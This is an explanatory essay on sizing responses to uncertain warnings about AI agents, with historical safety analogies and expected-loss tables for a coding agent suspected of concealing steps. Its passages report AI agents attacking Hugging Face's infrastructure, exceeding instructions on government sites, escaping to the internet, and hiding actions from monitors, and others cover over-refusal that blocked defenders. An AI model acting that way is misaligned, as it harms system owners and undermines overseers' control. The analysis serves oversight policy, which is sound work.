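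### Cars that seemed to accelerate by themselves

In November 1986, the American television programme *60 Minutes* reported that the Audi 5000 could surge forward while the driver was pressing the brake. It showed a car doing this without telling viewers that an expert had modified the transmission. Audi's American sales fell from about 74,000 cars in 1985 to about 12,000 in 1991. The scare did lasting damage, although a weak dollar and a recession must explain some of the fall.

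Government investigators concluded in 1989 that most of the drivers had pressed the accelerator by mistake. The drivers were sincere, and the Audi's pedals, which were arranged differently from those in most American cars, may have made the mistake more likely. The investigators also found that a fault in some cars could cause a brief surge, which might have startled drivers into pressing the wrong pedal harder. So the complaints were good evidence that something about the car led to accidents, but they didn't reliably identify what it was.

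Audi recalled the cars to fit a lock that keeps the gear lever in "park" until the driver presses the brake. This was a sensible response to an unexplained report because the lock helps whether the engine is faulty or the driver presses the wrong pedal, and it barely inconveniences drivers whose cars are fine.

In 2009 and 2010, Toyota recalled millions of cars because floor mats could trap the accelerator pedal and some pedals could stick. Many people suspected that the electronics were also at fault. The US road safety agency brought in NASA engineers, who spent about ten months looking for an electronic cause of dangerous acceleration and found none. Data recorders from crashed cars usually showed little or no braking, which suggested that drivers had pressed the accelerator instead of the brake.

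NASA's engineers wrote that no reasonable amount of testing could prove a system as complex as Toyota's free of errors, and that not finding proof of a fault did not vindicate it. The matter is not completely closed, because in 2013 an Oklahoma jury found Toyota liable for a fatal crash after hearing an expert criticise its software.

Toyota's critics were right about the mats and pedals. In 2014 the company agreed to pay $1.2 billion over a criminal charge and admitted that it had misled the public about them. "Toyotas accelerate by themselves" combined several claims, some true and some probably false, so anyone who accepted or rejected them all was bound to be wrong about something. A warning that "the agent hides things" could also combine true and false claims.

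### The AstraZeneca suspensions

On March 11, 2021, Denmark suspended AstraZeneca's Covid vaccine after reports of blood clots, including one death. Germany, France, Italy and Spain followed within days. The European Medicines Agency knew of 30 cases of clotting among about 5 million vaccinated people, which was no more than it would have expected without any vaccine. On March 18 it said the vaccine's benefits outweighed its risks, and most countries started using it again.

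But the doctors who raised the alarm had found a few patients with an unusual combination of clots and low levels of platelets, the blood cells that normally help clots to form. In April the agency listed this as a very rare side effect, affecting roughly one recipient in 100,000. The broader warning that the vaccine caused blood clots was mostly wrong, and regulators could separate this real risk from it only because doctors had described the patients in detail.

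The suspensions coincided with a sharp loss of confidence in the vaccine. In YouGov surveys, the share of people who thought it safe fell from 59% to 38% in Spain and from 54% to 36% in Italy between February and mid-March. Only 23% thought it safe in France, compared with 77% in Britain, which kept using it.

The suspensions probably explain part of the difference, since the British had heard about the clots too. But many of the British were also proud of a vaccine developed at Oxford, which may have contributed. The damage was narrower than some people had feared. *Sustained COVID-19 vaccine willingness after safety concerns over the Oxford-AstraZeneca vaccine* (Sønderskov, Dinesen and Østergaard, 2021) found that Danes remained as willing as before to be vaccinated against Covid in general. An overseer who suspends one model and explains why may not lose people's trust in the others.

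Whether a suspension was a mistake also depended on the alternatives. Denmark had few infections and enough doses of other vaccines, so it could drop AstraZeneca's altogether that April without leaving many people unprotected. In a country with a severe outbreak and no other vaccine, the same precaution could have killed far more people than the clots.

### How false alarms affect later warnings

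A false alarm can also do harm later by making people ignore the next one, which researchers call the cry-wolf effect. In *Human probability matching behaviour in response to alarms of varying reliability* (1995), Bliss, Gilson and Deaton gave 138 students a demanding task and interrupted them with alarms, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were real. About 90% of the students roughly matched the share of alarms they responded to with the share that were real. This is a bad strategy when the alarms all sound alike, because someone who responds to a quarter of them at random will miss about three-quarters of the real ones.

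If an overseer withdrew an agent every time a warning's chance of being true reached 7%, as the coding agent's did, about 93 of every 100 withdrawals would be unnecessary. If the engineers then behaved like the students, they would take only 7 in 100 of the overseer's warnings seriously, including warnings based on much better evidence.

There is some evidence outside the laboratory that false alarms lead people to ignore later warnings. About three-quarters of American tornado warnings used to be false alarms. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared areas with different false-alarm rates. Where the rate was one standard deviation higher, a fairly typical difference between areas, tornadoes killed between 12% and 29% more people than they otherwise would have. The areas could also differ in unmeasured ways, but the result is what one would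 expect if people had stopped heeding the warnings.

People don't always stop listening to warnings after a false alarm. Dow and Cutter (1998), in *Crying Wolf*, questioned South Carolina residents after two hurricanes in 1996 that had led to evacuation orders but missed them. Most said that the first false alarm had not affected their decision about the second storm. People may forgive a false alarm more easily when they can see that the danger was real and only just missed them. An overseer who withdraws a model over a tester's hunch can't show them that.

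Raising fewer alarms may not help much either. In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (2015), LeClerc and Joslyn had people decide night after night whether to salt a town's roads. Very high rates of false alarms led to worse decisions, but so did very low ones, because a system that rarely gives a false alarm also misses more freezing nights. Reducing false alarms slightly made no clear difference. When people were given the probability of frost along with advice on whether to salt, they made better decisions and were more willing to follow the advice. An overseer could do the same by writing "about 7%, unexplained" instead of "possible deception".

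### What restrictions on AI have cost

The Hugging Face incident also included an example of overcaution. While investigating the attack, the company tried to analyse its own logs with commercial AI models, but the models' safeguards blocked the work. Logs of a break-in are full of the attacker's commands, so a filter for dangerous text can easily flag a defender's work as an attack.

The attacking agents, meanwhile, were running without those safeguards because OpenAI wanted to measure its models' full capabilities. In later tests, the company found that its ordinary instructions and surrounding software could make its models more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure. In this case, the safeguards were missing from the attacking agents and hindered the people defending themselves, so adding or removing safeguards everywhere would have solved only one of the two problems.

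*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) measured how often safeguards block harmless requests, using 250 safe questions that sounded dangerous, such as how to "kill" a computer process. One version of Meta's Llama 2 refused 38% of them outright, while GPT-4 refused about 6%. Those models are old, and ordinary users would have met far fewer refusals because the questions were designed to provoke them.

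Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes filters that blocked more than 95% of attempts to get forbidden information out of a model, compared with 14% without them. An early version refused far too many harmless requests. The improved version refused only 0.38 percentage points more of ordinary traffic than the unprotected model, but needed about 24% more computing power. Even that small increase would mean 3,800 extra refusals per million requests, probably mostly affecting people such as security staff and biologists, whose normal work looks suspicious. Even when refusals are rare on average, they can do serious harm to a company in the middle of an attack.

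The loss from making a whole model unavailable is harder to measure, because nobody can observe what people would have done with it. Italy provided a rare test at the end of March 2023, when its data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, mainly over privacy and the lack of age checks. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT there for about four weeks. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) compared more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries. The Italians' output fell by about half in the first two working days of the block and then recovered. Searches for ways around the block rose at the same time, so many people seem to have kept using ChatGPT out of the authority's sight.

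The same researchers got a more mixed result in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), a later study of more than 36,000 programmers. Experienced programmers did less routine work during the ban, while less experienced ones briefly produced more and better code. ChatGPT was also much less capable in 2023 than today's coding agents, and programmers had been relying on it for only four months. Withdrawing a coding agent that does a large part of a team's work would probably be much more disruptive than two bad days, especially if nobody on the team could still do the work without it.

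## Choosing a response in proportion to the risk

The overseer thinks there is about a 7% chance that the coding agent conceals steps, and knows that organisations have done harm both by ignoring such doubts and by acting on them. A 7% chance that an agent misspells menu items calls for a very different response from a 7% chance that it leaks a customer database, so the overseer also has to estimate how much harm the agent would do if the warning is true, and how much people would lose by going without the agent.

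### When restricting beats doing nothing

Suppose an agent is unsound, which here means that it conceals steps, with probability *p*, and that an unsound agent in unrestricted use does harm *H*. If the overseer does nothing, the expected loss (the average over many cases with the same probability) is *p* × *H*. Withdrawing the agent prevents the harm but loses *C*, the value of its work, whether or not it was sound. Full restriction therefore has the smaller expected loss when:

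*p* × *H* > *C*, or equivalently *p* > *C* ÷ *H*

Say the organisation will use this agent for six months, until a new version replaces it, and would lose 1 unit by going without it for that long. Over the same period, an unsound agent would do 10 units of harm, mostly through faulty software that reaches customers. The threshold is then 1 ÷ 10, or 10%.

With only these two options, the overseer should have withdrawn the agent at 11%, after the five complaints, and restored it at 6.7%, after the clean test runs. Both figures depend on guesses, so a difference of about four percentage points is an uncomfortable basis for moving the agent from a complete ban to complete freedom.

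### Supervised use

Most overseers have an intermediate option, supervised use, in which a person reviews the agent's changes before they take effect. Suppose this takes staff time worth 0.2 units and prevents 70% of the harm, so that an unsound agent still does 3 units of harm. The expected loss is then 0.2 + 3*p*.

Supervision is better than doing nothing when 0.2 + 3*p* is less than 10*p*, which means *p* is above 0.2 ÷ 7, or about 2.9%. Withdrawal is better than supervision when 1 is less than 0.2 + 3*p*, which means *p* is above 0.8 ÷ 3, or about 27%. The table applies these comparisons to the probabilities the overseer has reached so far, with losses calculated from the unrounded probabilities.

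| Stage | Probability | Do nothing | Supervise | Withdraw | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any warning | 2% | 0.20 | 0.26 | 1 | Do nothing |
| One tester's report | 5.8% | 0.58 | 0.37 | 1 | Supervise |
| Five reports that share an origin | 11% | 1.13 | 0.54 | 1 | Supervise |
| Five independent reports | 83% | 8.32 | 2.70 | 1 | Withdraw |
| 2,000 clean runs, if the tests would have provoked the behaviour | 1.7% | 0.17 | 0.25 | 1 | Do nothing |
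| 2,000 clean runs, with an even chance that they could not | 6.7% | 0.67 | 0.40 | 1 | Supervise |

The overseer should therefore have put the agent under supervision after the first report and kept it there. Supervision would still be the best choice if the right figure were half or double 6.7%. But the overseer needs to judge correctly whether the testers had influenced one another, because five independent reports would have justified withdrawing the agent.

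The 70% is probably the weakest of the new numbers, because concealment could mislead a reviewer who relies on the agent's own account of its work. If supervision prevented only 20% of the harm, its expected loss would be 0.2 + 8*p*. This equals the loss from doing nothing and the loss from withdrawal at a probability of 10%, and one of those two is better at any other probability, so supervision would never be worth choosing. Reviewers should therefore compare the files themselves, and the overseer should plant some false closing messages to see how many the reviewers catch.

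### How the thresholds move with the harm

The table varies only the harm that an unsound agent would do and holds the costs of supervision and withdrawal fixed. If the harm doubles, both thresholds halve.

| Harm if unsound and unrestricted | Supervise above | Withdraw above | Best choice at 6.7% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 units | 14% | Never | Do nothing |
| 10 units | 2.9% | 27% | Supervise |
| 30 units | 1.0% | 8.9% | Supervise |
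| 100 units | 0.3% | 2.7% | Withdraw |

Two overseers who both accept the 6.7% figure can therefore make opposite decisions without either being wrong. A studio that uses the agent to prototype games might be in the top row, while a hospital that uses it to maintain its dosing software might be in the bottom row.

The top row also describes a company that would bear only 2 of the 10 units of loss, while its customers bear the other 8. If the company counts only its own losses, it will leave the agent unrestricted until the probability reaches 14% and will never withdraw it. This is one reason to have a regulator, who can count everyone's losses.

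The loss from restricting the agent matters as much as the harm it might cause. If a team can no longer do its work without the agent, withdrawing it might mean a loss of 3 units instead of 1. Supervision would then be better than withdrawal at any probability up to 93%.

The rule is harder to apply when the possible harm is very large. Sunstein (2003) writes in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* that a 1 in 100,000 chance of 100,000 deaths deserves extremely serious attention, and the expected loss of one death supports him. But someone can always imagine a harm large enough to make any probability seem too high. The 6.7% is the chance that the agent conceals steps, and only a small share of agents that do so would cause anything like a catastrophe, so the overseer should average the harm over everything an unsound agent might do. The overseer should also count the improbable but terrible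 consequences that restrictions can have.

### What it is worth to find out more

An overseer can also investigate before choosing. Suppose that, before running any tests, the overseer put the chance that the agent was unsound at 11% and could learn for certain whether it was. The overseer would withdraw an unsound agent at a loss of 1 and leave a sound one alone at no loss, so the expected loss would be 0.11. Supervising the agent without knowing has an expected loss of 0.54. Perfect information would therefore reduce the expected loss by about 0.43, so a test or delay that adds more than this to the loss can't be worthwhile, however accurate the test is.

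Real tests are worth less. If there is a 50% chance that 2,000 test runs could not provoke the behaviour, they have about a 5% chance of exposing the agent, in which case the overseer would withdraw it. If they find nothing, the probability that the agent has the behaviour falls to 6.7%, and the overseer supervises it anyway. On average, testing saves 0.11 units compared with supervising without testing. Reducing the chance that the tests could not provoke the behaviour from 50% to 10% would raise their value to 0.20 units, because a clean result would then lower the probability to 2.7%, which is low enough to lift the restriction. Making the tests that realistic is worthwhile if it costs less than 0.09 units.

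Information has value only if it might change the decision, so it is worth most where the choice is close. With these numbers, perfect information is worth 0.73 units at 27%, where supervision and withdrawal are equally good, but only 0.18 at 2% and 0.17 at 83%. A safety board with a limited budget for investigations should not automatically spend it on the most alarming warning, because if that warning is strong enough, the board already knows what to do.

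People also need to decide whether to use the agent while they investigate. If it had to stay out of use until they got a perfect answer, the investigation would be worthwhile only if it took less than about 12 of the 26 weeks. Using the agent under supervision in the meantime usually makes more sense, provided people could repair any harm it might do.

### Reversible steps and permanent harm

In the analysis so far, the overseer chooses once for the whole six months, but most restrictions can be changed after a few weeks. How much this helps depends on how the harm would arrive. Suppose a review of the logs will show by the end of the first month whether the agent is sound. The overseer will then lift its restrictions if it is sound, or withdraw it for the other five months if it is not. The table gives the expected losses at 6.7%.

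| During the first month | If the harm builds up evenly over six months | If all the harm comes in the first month of use |
|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 0.17 | 0.73 |
| Supervised use | 0.12 | 0.29 |
| No use at all | 0.22 | 0.22 |

If the harm builds up slowly, as when an agent leaves small faults in a program, keeping the agent out of use is the worst of the three choices. If the harm comes all at once, as in a leak of patients' records, a month without the agent is the best choice, even though six months without it would lose a whole unit. So a probability too low to justify a ban can still justify a short delay.

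A release may have irreversible effects even if the developer can withdraw the model later. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) propose a framework for deciding which AI incidents need an international response. They assess irreversibility separately, asking in turn whether people can contain the incident, regain control of the system, restore its previous technical state, and return society to its previous state. If a coding agent deletes a customer's files, a backup might restore the technical state, but the effects on people might still be irreversible if the customer had already paid wages from the wrong figures.

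A developer that publishes a model's weights can never recall the copies, whereas one that offers the model through an online interface can shut it off in minutes. Publishing the weights therefore requires much stronger evidence of safety, even when a fault is equally likely in both cases.

Gomez and colleagues also say that an incident should be escalated before anyone has confirmed harm if there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and nobody can see both the source of the risk and the resulting harm. Their precedent is the World Health Organization's rule that a single case of smallpox requires notification. These conditions suit an international alarm, which is disruptive to raise. For a step as mild as keeping full logs, requiring that harm be likely is much too strict, because very few vague warnings give enough evidence to meet that requirement.

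### Judging a policy for many warnings

An overseer who receives hundreds of warnings will restrict some sound agents, and each of those restrictions will look like a mistake afterwards. Signal detection theory offers a better way to judge such decisions than hindsight. Swets, Dawes and Monahan (2000), in *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions*, explain it using the pressure inside the eye, which is usually higher in people with glaucoma. In their illustration, healthy eyes have pressure scores from 0 to 40 and diseased eyes from 10 to 50. Because the ranges overlap, no cut-off can separate the two groups. A doctor who lowers the cut-off will find more disease but also alarm more healthy people, and raising it has the opposite effect.

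In their example of breast cancer screening, a doctor who orders further checks whenever the probability of cancer is above 5% catches 80% of cancers and alarms 20% of healthy women. Lowering the cut-off to 2% catches 95% and alarms 50%. If 10 in every 1,000 women have cancer, the lower cut-off finds 1.5 more cancers and alarms 297 more healthy women, or about 200 for each extra cancer. Comparing the percentages directly would give about two, which is right only if half the women have cancer. Whether the lower cut-off is worthwhile depends on how much early treatment helps and how burdensome the extra checks are.

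Swets and colleagues give a formula for the best cut-off. In the terms used here, it is:

required likelihood ratio = (prior probability sound ÷ prior probability unsound) × (loss from restricting a sound agent ÷ loss avoided by restricting an unsound one)

With a prior of 2%, the first fraction is 49. Supervising a sound agent loses 0.2 units, and supervising an unsound one saves 6.8 (the 7 units of harm prevented, less the 0.2 for supervision). The ratio required for supervision is therefore 49 × 0.2 ÷ 6.8, or about 1.4. The ratio required to move from supervision to withdrawal is about 18. These ratios are equivalent to the 2.9% and 27% thresholds but are convenient for a written policy. A single tester's report has a ratio of 3, which is enough for supervision but far too low for withdrawal.

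The table applies four policies to the 1,000 hypothetical test builds. Testers complain about 6 of the 20 unsound builds and 98 of the 980 sound ones.

| Policy | Unsound builds left unrestricted | Sound builds restricted | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never restrict | 20 | 0 | 200 |
| Supervise any build that draws a complaint | 14 | 98 | 179 |
| Withdraw any build that draws a complaint | 14 | 98 | 244 |
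| Supervise every build | 0 | 980 | 260 |

Supervising after a complaint is the best of the four policies, although 98 of its 104 restrictions are unnecessary. Abolishing it because of those 98 would make things worse. Of its 179 units of loss, 140 come from the 14 unsound builds that nobody complained about. Moving the threshold can't reduce that part of the loss, so the organisation should next spend money on better testing rather than on arguing about how to respond to complaints.

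People are not very good at setting such thresholds by feel. In the two experiments in *User Settings of Cue Thresholds for Binary Categorization Decisions*, participants used an alert with adjustable sensitivity to help decide whether products were faulty. They all knew how common faults were and how much they would lose for each kind of error, yet every group set the alert badly on average. The group that came closest to the best setting also knew how often a product was faulty when the alert sounded. Likewise, a safety board is probably better off hearing that 6 in 104 complaints are right than that testers complain about 30% of unsound agents.

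A policy of considering each complaint separately is also weak because every one may fall just short of the threshold. Gomez and colleagues propose grouping minor incidents that share a cause and assessing them together, as European rules already require banks to do with computer failures. The overseer should do the same with complaints, after checking how independent they are.

### Who has to prove what

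People who accept this arithmetic can still disagree about who has to supply the evidence. Some would restrict a model only on solid evidence of a problem. They argue that most vague warnings are false alarms, that a developer cannot easily answer an accusation without details, and that a competitor could delay a product with an anonymous note. Others would make the developer show that the model is safe once someone raises a reasonable doubt. They point out that the developer has the logs and the model, and that requiring proof from critics gives it a reason not to look closely for problems. The subpostmasters who disputed Horizon's figures, for example, had to make their case without seeing the system's records.

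Environmental lawyers have had this argument for decades over the precautionary principle, which has many versions. In the 1992 Rio Declaration, governments agreed that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. In the 1998 Wingspread Declaration, a group of scientists, officials and activists dropped the limit to serious or irreversible damage and put the burden of proof on whoever proposes the risky activity. Sunstein quotes four versions distinguished by the legal scholar Richard Stewart. The last column applies them to the coding agent.

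| Version | What it requires | For the coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Nonpreclusion | Uncertainty must not rule out regulation | The overseer may supervise it at 7% |
| Margin of safety | Keep the activity below the level at which anyone has found or predicted harm | Use it only on projects where a hidden fault would do little damage |
| Best available technology | Require the best safeguards unless supporters show there is no appreciable risk | Keep full logs and the best monitoring until the developer shows this |
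| Prohibitory | Ban the activity unless supporters show there is no appreciable risk | Withdraw it until the developer shows this |

Sunstein considers the weak versions of the precautionary principle sensible, even obvious, since people buy smoke alarms without proof that there will be a fire. He objects to the strong versions. He argues that restrictions create risks too, so a rule against creating any risk forbids both the activity and the restriction, and "leads in no direction at all". He thinks the strong principle seems to give guidance only because people notice some risks and overlook others. They feel losses more keenly than missed gains, and they worry most about dangers that come easily to mind. He cites a comparison in which Europe had been more cautious about hormones in beef and the United States more cautious about mad cow disease.

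Restricting an AI system can create risks. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that OpenAI expected limits on its Astra model's hacking abilities to also stop some agencies and businesses from fixing their own security weaknesses. An overseer who considered only misuse, or only the tester's warning, would miss this kind of harm to people who rely on the agent.

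One reply to Sunstein is that governments have often been too slow to act, as in the case studies he cites on asbestos and other hazards. A rule that leans towards caution might correct that habit even if its logic is bad. Another reply is that the risks on the two sides may differ in kind, because people can recover from a month without a useful tool but not from some harms. This is a good reply where it applies, but it supports comparing the risks, which is what Sunstein wants. Perhaps the best reply is an argument by Jonathan Wiener, whom Sunstein cites. Wiener accepts that shifting the burden of proof can lead to overregulation, but he supports doing it because whoever proposes an activity is best placed to find out how safe it is.

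A developer required to show that there is no appreciable risk may never succeed, because no number of clean runs removes the doubt about whether its tests could provoke the behaviour. A requirement to bring the probability below 2.9% can be met with 2,000 clean runs in tests realistic enough to reduce that doubt to 10%. A requirement like this is strict, but it rewards the developer for improving its tests.

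The demand for solid evidence fails in a different case. An overseer who does nothing below a probability of, say, 50% would have left the agent unrestricted at 11%, with an expected loss of 1.13 units instead of 0.54 under supervision. As an alternative to both demands, the European Commission's guidelines of 2000 recommend measures in proportion to the chosen level of protection, based on the benefits and drawbacks of acting and of not acting. Sunstein similarly suggests, for the weak principle, that weak evidence should lead to more research, somewhat stronger evidence to public disclosure, and still stronger evidence to controls.

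For the coding agent, this would mean that the overseer can impose supervision based on one report, and that the developer has to provide any evidence only it can produce. A refusal would also be informative. Suppose a developer would hand over its records 90% of the time if its agent were sound, but only 50% of the time if it were unsound. A refusal then has a likelihood ratio of 5 and raises the probability that the agent is unsound from 6.7% to about 26%, almost high enough to justify withdrawing it. If the developer refuses all such requests for legal reasons, the ratio is close to 1 and the overseer learns almost nothing.

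### Staged releases, pauses and withheld models

OpenAI's handling of Astra in 2026 is an unusually well-documented case of graded restriction. The concern came from measurements rather than a vague warning, but the company acted before it had proof. On August 7, OpenAI wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it "cannot rule out" that the model had reached the level it calls Critical. At that level, a model can, without human help, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems. OpenAI paused only the internal activities that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, which is close to the "best available technology" version of the precautionary principle.

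OpenAI's safety policy had already committed it to pausing development at the Critical level, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). The article described the pause as the first time OpenAI had paused any part of development over safety. By the start of September, further tests had confirmed the rating. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a staged release in which most users would get the model without its strongest hacking abilities. A small group of testers would get those abilities first, followed by a wider programme for people who defend computer systems. In a separate cybersecurity plan, OpenAI argues against both unrestricted release and access for only a few chosen organisations.

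OpenAI restricted its own research after the Hugging Face attack. The table lists the restrictions and what the company published about ending them.

| Step | Stated condition for ending it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Stop research models from running code or using internet tools (July) | Staff check each piece of work and decide whether it can safely resume | Some work resumed under new controls, and some needed further changes |
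| Pause a type of training for models meant for release | None published beforehand | It lasted two weeks, while staff strengthened the test environments and extended monitoring |
| Hold back the largest training run | More evidence that the model behaves as intended | It restarted on August 28, after new safety and security requirements were in place |
| Pause training of the latest models (late September) | Confidence that additional safeguards are in place | Training resumed on October 1, after tests of the defences |

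OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes checking each piece of work separately, which means safe work doesn't have to wait for dangerous work. The company also moved safety research to the new environments first. This is sensible, because stopping safety research would prolong the pause. But OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored, and wrote that the security changes had caused great cost and delay.

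OpenAI's stated conditions were rather vague, and it published no figure for how much evidence of good behaviour the largest run would need. It reported a test modelled on the Hugging Face attack, in which GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, attacked the surrounding systems in 56% of attempts and Astra never did. That is encouraging, even though models may recognise when they are being tested. But OpenAI hadn't announced what result would have kept the run on hold, so outsiders can't tell whether it set its standard before or after seeing the results.

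The September pause had a similar weakness, because no one outside OpenAI could check whether the condition for ending it had been met. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that the company would resume only when it was confident in its additional safeguards, and that it expected to "hit pause" again. Before restarting, OpenAI ran a more concrete test. It had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and fixed the previously unknown flaws they found (Reuters, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026). It also barred the models from the internet.

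The accounts differ on what prompted that pause. Condon links it to agents that exceeded their instructions on federal websites during the summer, while Reuters links it to a research model that used a configuration error to reach the internet in September. The difference matters for ending the pause because barring internet access addresses the configuration error directly but does less to explain why agents exceed their instructions. Reuters adds that METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had found several other weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system earlier in the year, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the two organisations it had patched everything that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs.

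Developers disagree about whether to pause alone. In February 2026, Anthropic withdrew a promise to stop training if its models outgrew its ability to control them, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Its reasoning was partly about what would happen if one developer paused while others carried on. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in August that the field would have to agree on shared standards but that his company would "act unilaterally in the meantime", as quoted in ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026). By November, Anthropic had still paused the release of new advanced models, despite having withdrawn its earlier promise.

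A pause by one developer may reduce expected loss less than it seems to, because customers can move to a competitor whose model is no safer. It still prevents any harm the developer's own models would do during training and testing, such as the attack on Hugging Face. A hospital that withdraws a suspect agent doesn't have this problem, because withdrawing the agent protects its patients' records from it whatever other hospitals do.

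### Deciding in advance when a restriction ends

The conditions for ending a restriction are much easier to agree on the day it begins, before anyone has grown tired of it. Without agreed conditions, the restriction may end because a customer complained, or stay for years because nobody wants to be responsible for lifting it.

For the coding agent, the overseer can calculate when to end supervision. Supervision stops being worthwhile when the probability that the agent is unsound falls below 2.9%, and that probability is now 6.7%. If an unsound agent conceals a step once in every 1,000 tasks, about 900 ordinary tasks with no concealed step found would bring the probability below the threshold. If reviewers catch only half of all concealments, it would take about 1,800. These have to be real tasks, because more runs of the same artificial tests would barely change the probability. Reviewers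 should check some of the tasks, on low-risk projects, only after they are finished, in case the agent behaves better when a person approves each change.

The same note should list what would tighten the restriction. One confirmed case of concealment would raise the probability to nearly 100% and justify withdrawal. If the model were replaced with a new version, the 900 tasks would count for less, because they are evidence about the old one.

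After supervision ends, the overseer can keep the logs and set a limit on how often closing messages may omit a step. Gomez and colleagues recommend this kind of monitoring for harms that never quite reach zero. They follow the example of banks, which expect some fraud and investigate when losses exceed a set tolerance. If the agent normally omits a minor command from 2 in 100 closing messages, the overseer needn't reopen the case for each omission, but should find out what has changed if the rate rises to 6 in 100.

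## Reporting channels and legal duties that shape what overseers hear

The overseer of the coding agent had a decision to make only because a tester mentioned an odd session. The tester had no log and little to gain, so she could easily have kept quiet. Which warnings reach an overseer depends on whether people know where to report, whether the law requires them to, and what they expect to happen to them afterwards. Aviation has collected such reports systematically for fifty years.

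### How the Aviation Safety Reporting System works

On December 1, 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountaintop on its way into Dulles Airport, near Washington, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline told its own pilots about the incident, but NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) explains that no system existed for telling pilots at other airlines.

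The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, started a reporting programme in 1975 and promised not to use reports against the people who sent them. According to *Acquisition and Use of Incident Data*, people in aviation had misgivings, because the FAA also enforces the rules. The FAA therefore asked NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, to receive the reports instead. NASA opened the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) in April 1976. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describes how it handles a report:

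1. A pilot, controller, mechanic or anyone else describes something that seemed unsafe. A strip at the top of the form holds the sender's name and contact details.
2. Two analysts with long experience in aviation read the report within five working days. Staff combine it with any other reports of the same event.
3. If the report describes a hazard, NASA sends an alert, without names, to an organisation that can fix it.
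4. An analyst may phone the sender to clear up anything confusing.
5. NASA removes the identifying details, returns the strip as proof of filing, keeps no copy of it and destroys the original report.
6. Reports chosen for closer analysis go into a public database, and a monthly newsletter prints extracts.

People also have a selfish reason to report. Under the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), a pilot who breaks a rule and reports it to NASA within ten days will not be fined or have her licence suspended, even if the FAA learns of the violation from someone else. This protection applies only if the violation was unintentional, the pilot had no other violation on record in the previous five years, and the case does not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence. The FAA can still record that she broke the rule. NASA passes on reports of crimes and accidents with the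 names attached, but the FAA may not ask who sent any other report. The FAA wrote in 2021 that NASA had never breached this confidentiality.

NASA can only send the alert and publish the reply; it cannot order a fix. In 2023, for example, the FAA confirmed in reply to one alert that two of its charts showed different directions for the same holding pattern, and promised a correction. In reply to another, Los Angeles airport agreed to repaint and move a marking that pilots could misread in bad weather.

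### What fifty years of reports can show

By April 2026, NASA had received more than 2.3 million reports and issued over 8,150 alerts, or about one for every 280 reports. It credits the reporting system with contributing to several reforms, including the 1981 rule against non-essential conversation in the cockpit during critical parts of a flight. But NASA is judging its own programme, and it concedes that the number of accidents prevented is "unknowable". The replies to individual alerts are better evidence because they identify a hazard and describe what somebody did about it.

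Reports to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) cannot give an accident rate. NASA received about 400 a month in the first years and 8,841 a month in 2023, but flying did not become more than twenty times as hazardous. The number of reports fell by 39% between 2019 and 2020, presumably because the pandemic grounded so many flights. When it rose again, NASA called the surge a sign of a healthy safety culture, according to AVweb's *NASA Says ASRS Record Numbers Reflect ‘Healthy Safety Culture’*. That interpretation may be right, but it treats the count as a measure of people's willingness to report.

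The FAA advises against using the reports to measure trends or distributions. Some groups report more readily than others, and some people report mainly to protect themselves, though the FAA thinks this is becoming less common. Honest reports can also be inaccurate. Even senior pilots' estimates of how far an aircraft dropped in turbulence often differ considerably from the flight recorder's figure. Nobody investigates the reports except those that lead to alerts. The FAA still considers the reports very effective for finding hazards that deserve further analysis.

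### The warnings before the Washington collision

In January 2025, an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing all 67 people on board. *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* (Homendy, 2026) presents the findings of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates such accidents. One airline reporting programme had received 85 pilot reports of close calls between helicopters and airplanes near the airport between February 2020 and October 2024, about 18 a year. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) and other systems held more reports.

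Position data gave much larger numbers. Helicopters on two routes came within 500 feet of airplanes an average of 5.6 times a month, or about 67 times a year. Under a looser definition, within one nautical mile sideways and 400 feet vertically, there were 390 encounters a month. The number of close calls depends on how a close call is defined, so the NTSB recommended an objective definition and a public database.

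The FAA had access to many of these sources but missed the risk. Its software flagged 874 events around the airport between June 2022 and May 2025. Reviewers looked mainly at whether someone had broken a rule, and they classified none of the events as a near midair collision. According to the Washington Examiner's *NTSB*, an NTSB investigator said that managers "often discouraged filing reports because it made the facility look bad" and that staff feared retaliation. Controllers at the airport had identified the collision site as a hotspot and proposed changes to the helicopter routes, but met resistance higher up.

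So a confidential channel can work as designed and still fail to prevent the accident. Reports also have to reach people who could act on them. Most helicopter operators did not know that their aircraft had been triggering collision warnings in airliners. One operator changed its procedures when it found out.

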